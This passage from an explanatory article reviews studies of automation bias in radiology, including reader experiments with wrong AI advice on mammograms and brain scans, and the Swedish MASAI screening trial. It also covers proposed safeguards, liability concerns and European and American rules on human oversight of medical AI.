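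Pesapane, lead author of the Milan experiment, wrote in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows where the software found something but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing. Sánchez adds that explanations computed after the fact are approximations, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. Heatmaps may reduce deference to wrong grades, but the reduction by half was measured in six readers, who probably did the rounds in a fixed order.

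### False alarms on brain scans

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, controlled for the order of readings with and without AI. An aneurysm is a bulge in the wall of an artery, and it can kill if it bursts in the brain. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms on 20 scans, using a commercial AI for half of them. At least four weeks later they read all 20 again with the halves exchanged, so practice could not favour either condition.

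Ten of the scans contained at least one false alarm, typically a looping vessel or a normal widening where a small artery branches off. As in the 2023 experiment, the researchers began with cases the AI got right, to build trust. This experiment used five such cases. They also told the readers to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

Readers rated each stretch of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present). The table shows how they responded where the AI had raised a false alarm.

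| Group (three readers each) | Rated "certainly absent" without AI | Rated "certainly absent" with AI | Follow-up MRI advised without AI | Follow-up MRI advised with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with 6–12 months of neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 9 | 21 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 7 | 9 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 8 | 6 |

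Only the residents' changes were statistically significant. Their ratings without AI were almost identical to the neuroradiologists', so the false alarms must have led them to change judgements they could make well enough on their own. The residents would also have sent more than twice as many of these patients for another scan. This is the clearest evidence in any of the experiments that errors of commission can affect a patient's care.

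When the AI was right, the same residents found all of the aneurysms with its help, compared with 69% on their own. All three groups also read faster with the AI.

The neuroradiologists' resistance is encouraging, but it comes from three people and ten scans, and it may not carry over fully to a clinic. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that legal risk would make them feel obliged to follow up anything the AI flagged, even if they doubted it. The experiment also did not include aneurysms that the AI missed. Many of the readers assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about what it might overlook.

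### Advice from a person, and AI that is usually right

None of these experiments shows whether wrong advice misleads doctors more when it comes from an AI than from a colleague. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues had already examined this in *Do as AI say* (2021), with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays with written advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from an AI and half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

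Radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The label made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, yet it influenced their diagnoses about as much. The researchers randomised which cases carried the wrong advice, so differences in case difficulty probably don't explain the gap, though they probably explain part of the gap in the 2023 experiment. Nobody worked without advice, so this experiment also cannot show how much the right advice helped and how much the wrong advice harmed.

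Wrong advice from software can reach mammogram readers more often than wrong advice from a colleague, even if both would mislead them equally. Doctors usually ask a colleague after forming their own view, as Gaube and colleagues note, but software can show its answer on every case before the doctor starts.

All these experiments except the Swedish one deliberately included many errors. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, describes a 2025 experiment in which 12 screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without an approved AI. Their AUC rose from 0.93 unaided to 0.97 with the AI. AUC is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen cancer-free case. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%,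 though neither change was statistically significant.

The radiologists looked at less of the breast when they used the AI (9.5% of its area, versus 11.1% without it) and spent longer on the actual lesions (5.4 seconds, versus 4.4). Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is true as long as the AI marks the right places. But a reader who searches less elsewhere is more likely to overlook a cancer that the AI did not mark. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers acknowledged that overreliance on the AI could lead to missed cancers but considered the risk relatively low because the AI is accurate.

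A simple calculation shows how the British and Dutch-led results can both be right. Suppose the AI misses a share *m* of cancers, readers lose *h* points of sensitivity on those, and they gain *g* points on the rest. Then:

change in sensitivity = (1 − *m*)*g* − *mh*

Taib and colleagues measured a drop of 32 points, which can serve as *h*. In their test set the AI missed 35% of the cancers, so readers would have needed to gain about 17 points on the other cancers to offset this drop. If the AI missed 10%, a gain of under four points would be enough. An AI can therefore improve a radiologist's overall results while making the radiologist much more likely to miss the cancers that the AI misses. As with *w* earlier, *h* might change if the AI erred less often.

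### Experience and the type of error

| Experiment | Readers | Wrong advice | Unaided baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27, from beginners to experts | Wrong BI-RADS grades | No |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | 3, all with over five years in breast imaging | The AI's own errors | Yes, always first |
| Taib and colleagues | 10, median 14 years | Missed cancers and false alarms | Yes, always first |
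| Pesapane and colleagues | 6, at three levels of experience | Grades one category off | Yes, apparently always first |
| Kim and colleagues | 9, with six months to 14 years of neuroradiology | False alarms | Yes, in balanced order |
| Gaube and colleagues | 265, average 6 years | Wrong written advice | No |
| Gommers and colleagues | 12, median 12 years | None added | Yes |

Experience seems to protect radiologists better against false alarms than against misses. The neuroradiologists ignored false alarms, and the British screening readers did better on those cases with the AI than without it. But the British readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, lost nearly half their sensitivity when the AI missed a cancer. Wrong grades fall in between, since experts resisted them more than beginners did but still followed many. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists with more experience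 were more accurate overall, but experience did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice.

One likely reason is that a false alarm is easy to check. The AI marks a place, and an expert who looks there can recognise a harmless loop of blood vessel. To check that the AI has missed nothing, the radiologist must search the whole image, which is the work the AI was supposed to reduce.

Radiologists also get far more practice with false alarms than with misses. Kim and colleagues consider an AI with a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%, used where 2% of patients have an aneurysm. Among 1,000 patients, it would catch about 18 of the 20 aneurysms and raise a false alarm on 162 patients without one. About one alarm in ten would be real. (The paper gives one in nine, apparently from dividing the true alarms by the false ones instead of by all alarms.) A radiologist would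 see roughly 90 false alarms for every miss, and would usually learn of the miss only if the aneurysm became apparent later.

This account is still tentative because the experiments differed in their images, software and tasks as well as in the type of error. A direct test would give beginners and experts the same cases, including both misses and false alarms by the AI, and have half of each group start without the AI.

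## What the findings mean for human oversight

Hospitals and regulators rely on human oversight, an arrangement in which a person can check, correct or overrule an AI system's output. In breast screening, that person is normally the radiologist who reads the mammogram. The experiments with wrong advice challenge this reliance through a short argument:

1. A radiologist protects a patient from an AI's error only by noticing the problem and acting on it.
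2. Radiologists who saw wrong advice often failed to do so.
3. A radiologist's presence is therefore not, by itself, evidence that anyone will catch the AI's errors.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, though the radiologist doesn't have to know that the AI is wrong. It is enough to find the cancer before looking at the AI's output. Noticing an error doesn't help if the radiologist fails to act on it, and two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said that legal risk would make them follow up alarms they doubted.

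The evidence that radiologists overlook an AI's errors comes from experiments in which the AI usually erred far more often than a commercial product would, and no patient was at risk. Nobody knows how often radiologists overlook such errors in a clinic. Even without that figure, a hospital that relies on radiologists to catch the AI's errors needs evidence that they do. The findings don't show that oversight is useless, since the experts in the 2023 experiment still graded nearly half of the wrongly labelled mammograms correctly.

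### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that radiologists and AI can work well together comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial in Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. Sixteen radiologists did the readings, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

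In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a workflow in which the AI, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could always see the score. For scores of 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists saw only after a first look without the marks. They were instructed to recall the women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they made the final decision.

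The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
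|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using the AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could be anywhere from a reduction of a third to a modest increase. The researchers ruled out an increase of more than 20%, which was their aim. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the counts, but the difference could be due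 to chance.

The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra detections were therefore probably cancers that would not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for some cancers that would never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis.

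Lång and colleagues designed the workflow to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when the AI score was low and to miss fewer cancers when it was high. Deferring to the scores in this way is reasonable if they predict cancer well, and in the interim results they did. About one in 5,000 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 14 with a score of 10.

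The radiologists in the study by Lång and colleagues also overruled the AI often. At the interim analysis, they had recalled 189 of the 490 examinations in its top risk group, and 136 of those women had cancer. This fits the earlier finding that experienced readers resist false alarms, since 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years in breast imaging. Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias because the false-positive rate had not risen. That rate can show whether radiologists are following the AI's false alarms, but it does not count cancers they miss because the AI scored them low.

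### Better overall, worse on the AI's misses

Radiologists can find more cancers overall with an AI while overlooking more of those it misses, as the calculation for the British and Dutch-led experiments showed. For example, if the AI flags 90 of 100 cancers, radiologists using it might find 80 of those 90 instead of 70, but only two of the other ten instead of five. Their total would rise from 75 to 82.

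MASAI compared totals of this kind, so its published detection rates cannot show whether radiologists became worse at finding the cancers that the AI scored low. The AI never analysed the comparison group's mammograms, so nobody knows which of that group's cancers it would have missed. The researchers planned to store the trial's mammograms to test updated software. They could also run the original version on the comparison group's mammograms and check whether unaided double reading found more of the low-scoring cancers. This would not separate the AI's influence from the loss of the second reader, but a programme considering this workflow would need to know the combined effect anyway.

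That loss matters because a wrongly low score also removed the second radiologist, who might have caught the error. Of the 244 cancers detected in the AI group by the interim analysis, 36 had scores of 1 to 9, and six of those had scores of 7 or below and no marks. Radiologists clearly did not dismiss every mammogram the AI scored low. Estimating how many cancers they missed in the same group requires data on interval cancers, sorted by score. Fewer invasive lobular cancers were detected with AI (31 against 40), although the difference could easily be due to chance.

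The balance may also change with time. The increase in cancer detection rose from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggested that radiologists' growing trust in the AI might be one reason. The same trust could make radiologists less likely to catch cancers the AI misses, and Lång and colleagues warned that good results might lead to over-reliance.

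### Showing confidence and training readers

The 2023 experiment tested no safeguards, but Dratsch proposed three in the RSNA release: showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reaches its results, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. According to AuntMinnie, an accompanying editorial by Pascal Baltzer of the Medical University of Vienna recommended continuous training, performance benchmarking with feedback, transparent and validated algorithms, and the use of AI as a background triage system.

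A study from the December 2026 RSNA conference tested a way to show radiologists the AI's confidence in its predictions. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?*, describes software that sorts the predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain zone, where radiologists should rely on their own judgement. Average sensitivity was 95% with this guidance (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity did not differ significantly.

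This is a large improvement, but the test differed greatly from ordinary screening. Of the cases that unaided readers cleared, only 66.4% were free of cancer. In a screening programme that figure is above 99%, so the test set must have contained an unusually high share of cancers. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, called for larger reader studies. The approach also works only if the AI usually assigns low confidence to its errors. If it placed a cancer among the reliable negatives, that label could mislead a radiologist more than an ordinary low score would.

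The evidence on training is discouraging. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that training does not prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of instruction that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

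Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If it came entirely from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT's advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. The result does show that a certificate in AI literacy is not proof that its holder will catch errors. Practice on cases where the AI failed, with the right answer shown afterwards, might work better than general instruction, but none of these experiments compared the two.

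### Accountability and the risk of a lawsuit

Making radiologists accountable should encourage them to check the AI, but this depends on what others blame them for. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments with mock juries led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. When a radiologist had missed an abnormality that the AI had flagged, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in a brain bleed case and 78.7% of the time in a lung cancer case. Jurors were more lenient if the AI had agreed with the radiologist, or if they learned the AI's error rate.

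Fear of such verdicts gives radiologists a reason to follow up every alarm, even those they believe are false. It gives them less reason to look for cancers the AI has missed, because agreeing with the AI offers some protection in court. Yet experienced screening readers did worst when the AI missed a cancer. Mock verdicts are not evidence of what radiologists do, and Sánchez classifies the claim that AI increases defensive testing as an untested hypothesis.

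In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. A law that protected only doctors who followed the AI would give them even more reason to defer to it. Baltzer's version of accountability avoids this problem because benchmarking can compare a radiologist's decisions with what patients turned out to have, whether or not the AI agreed.

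### An unaided first read, or AI in the background

Pesapane and colleagues suggested that radiologists first read without AI and record their impression, according to AuntMinnieEurope. Their own experiment gives little reason to expect this would prevent errors, because wrong AI grades misled readers almost as often when shown after a first read as when shown before one. The stronger argument for recording the first read is that a department can later count how often the AI led its radiologists to abandon a correct grade, which it can't do if it records only the final answer. But the extra step takes time, and saving time is a main reason for buying the software.

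Hiding the AI's output protects the first judgement more fully. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* describes GEMINI, a British study in which two readers, and a third if they disagreed, decided without seeing the AI's result. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram with the AI's marks. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which the AI likewise acted as an independent third reader and could send cases to a consensus meeting.

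In these workflows, when the AI misses a cancer, the miss cannot lower the first readers' sensitivity, because they are never told that the AI found nothing. A false alarm can still sway the senior panel. The workflows also add work, since people read all the cases they read before plus the extra ones the AI flags.

Triage saves work by giving some mammograms less human attention. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, found that triage workflows left detection about the same (ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07) and cut recalls by 11%. Detection held steady partly because the threshold in each study had been set to preserve the programme's usual sensitivity. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian analysis of past examinations in which triage could have cut human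 reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Leaving the low-risk examinations unread removes the risk that the AI will bias a radiologist's reading of them, along with the radiologist's chance to catch cancers the AI misses.

### Local audits

Even the most careful radiologist cannot see some AI failures. Sánchez cites a sepsis-warning model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. A later check of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the error rate.

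*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a statement from five radiology societies, recommends testing a system on the local population before use and monitoring it afterwards for declining accuracy. It also warns that fatigue and short staffing may worsen automation bias, and programmes often want AI because they are short of radiologists.

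To find out how many of the AI's errors radiologists catch, a programme would need to audit more than the software. It would need to link each interval cancer to the AI's score and, ideally, to the grade the radiologist gave before seeing that score. Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinicians override the AI and periodically testing them without it, but acknowledges that nobody has validated these measures. A low override rate could mean that the AI is very accurate or that clinicians are not checking its suggestions.

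### European and American rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias. Providers build some of these measures into the product and can leave others to the deployer, such as a hospital. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor the system in use.

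These duties do not yet bind medical AI. An amendment to the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The new start date for high-risk AI in medical devices is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm CMS. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment also clarified the scope of a grace period for systems already on the market. Older products may therefore stay outside these rules until their design changes significantly. The rules could change again, because the European Commission has proposed making medical-device law the primary framework for medical AI (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

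In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on which clinical decision support software is regulated as a medical device. Software is excluded only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on them, and if it does not analyse medical images. Mammography AI analyses images, so it is a device however well it explains its output. For software that detects and diagnoses cancer on images, separate FDA rules require manufacturers to show that readers perform better with it than without it.

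The experiments support the duties to monitor a system in use and to choose competent overseers, since beginners were the easiest to mislead in several of them. They also support the power to override the AI, which MASAI's radiologists used on most of the cases it rated highest-risk. The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias looks like a much weaker protection, because wrong advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had studied how to question AI output.

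The American condition of independent review, where it applies, has a similar weakness, because a clinician who can check a recommendation may not do so. The radiologists in the 2023 experiment had the mammograms in front of them and still gave the wrong grade in most cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong.

The FDA's requirement for better reader performance is closer to what the experiments support, but an average improvement can hide a drop in accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. Manufacturers could report readers' accuracy on those cases separately, with and without the AI's help. Taib and colleagues did this with ten readers and 60 mammograms. A regulator would want more readers and more mammograms for a reliable estimate.
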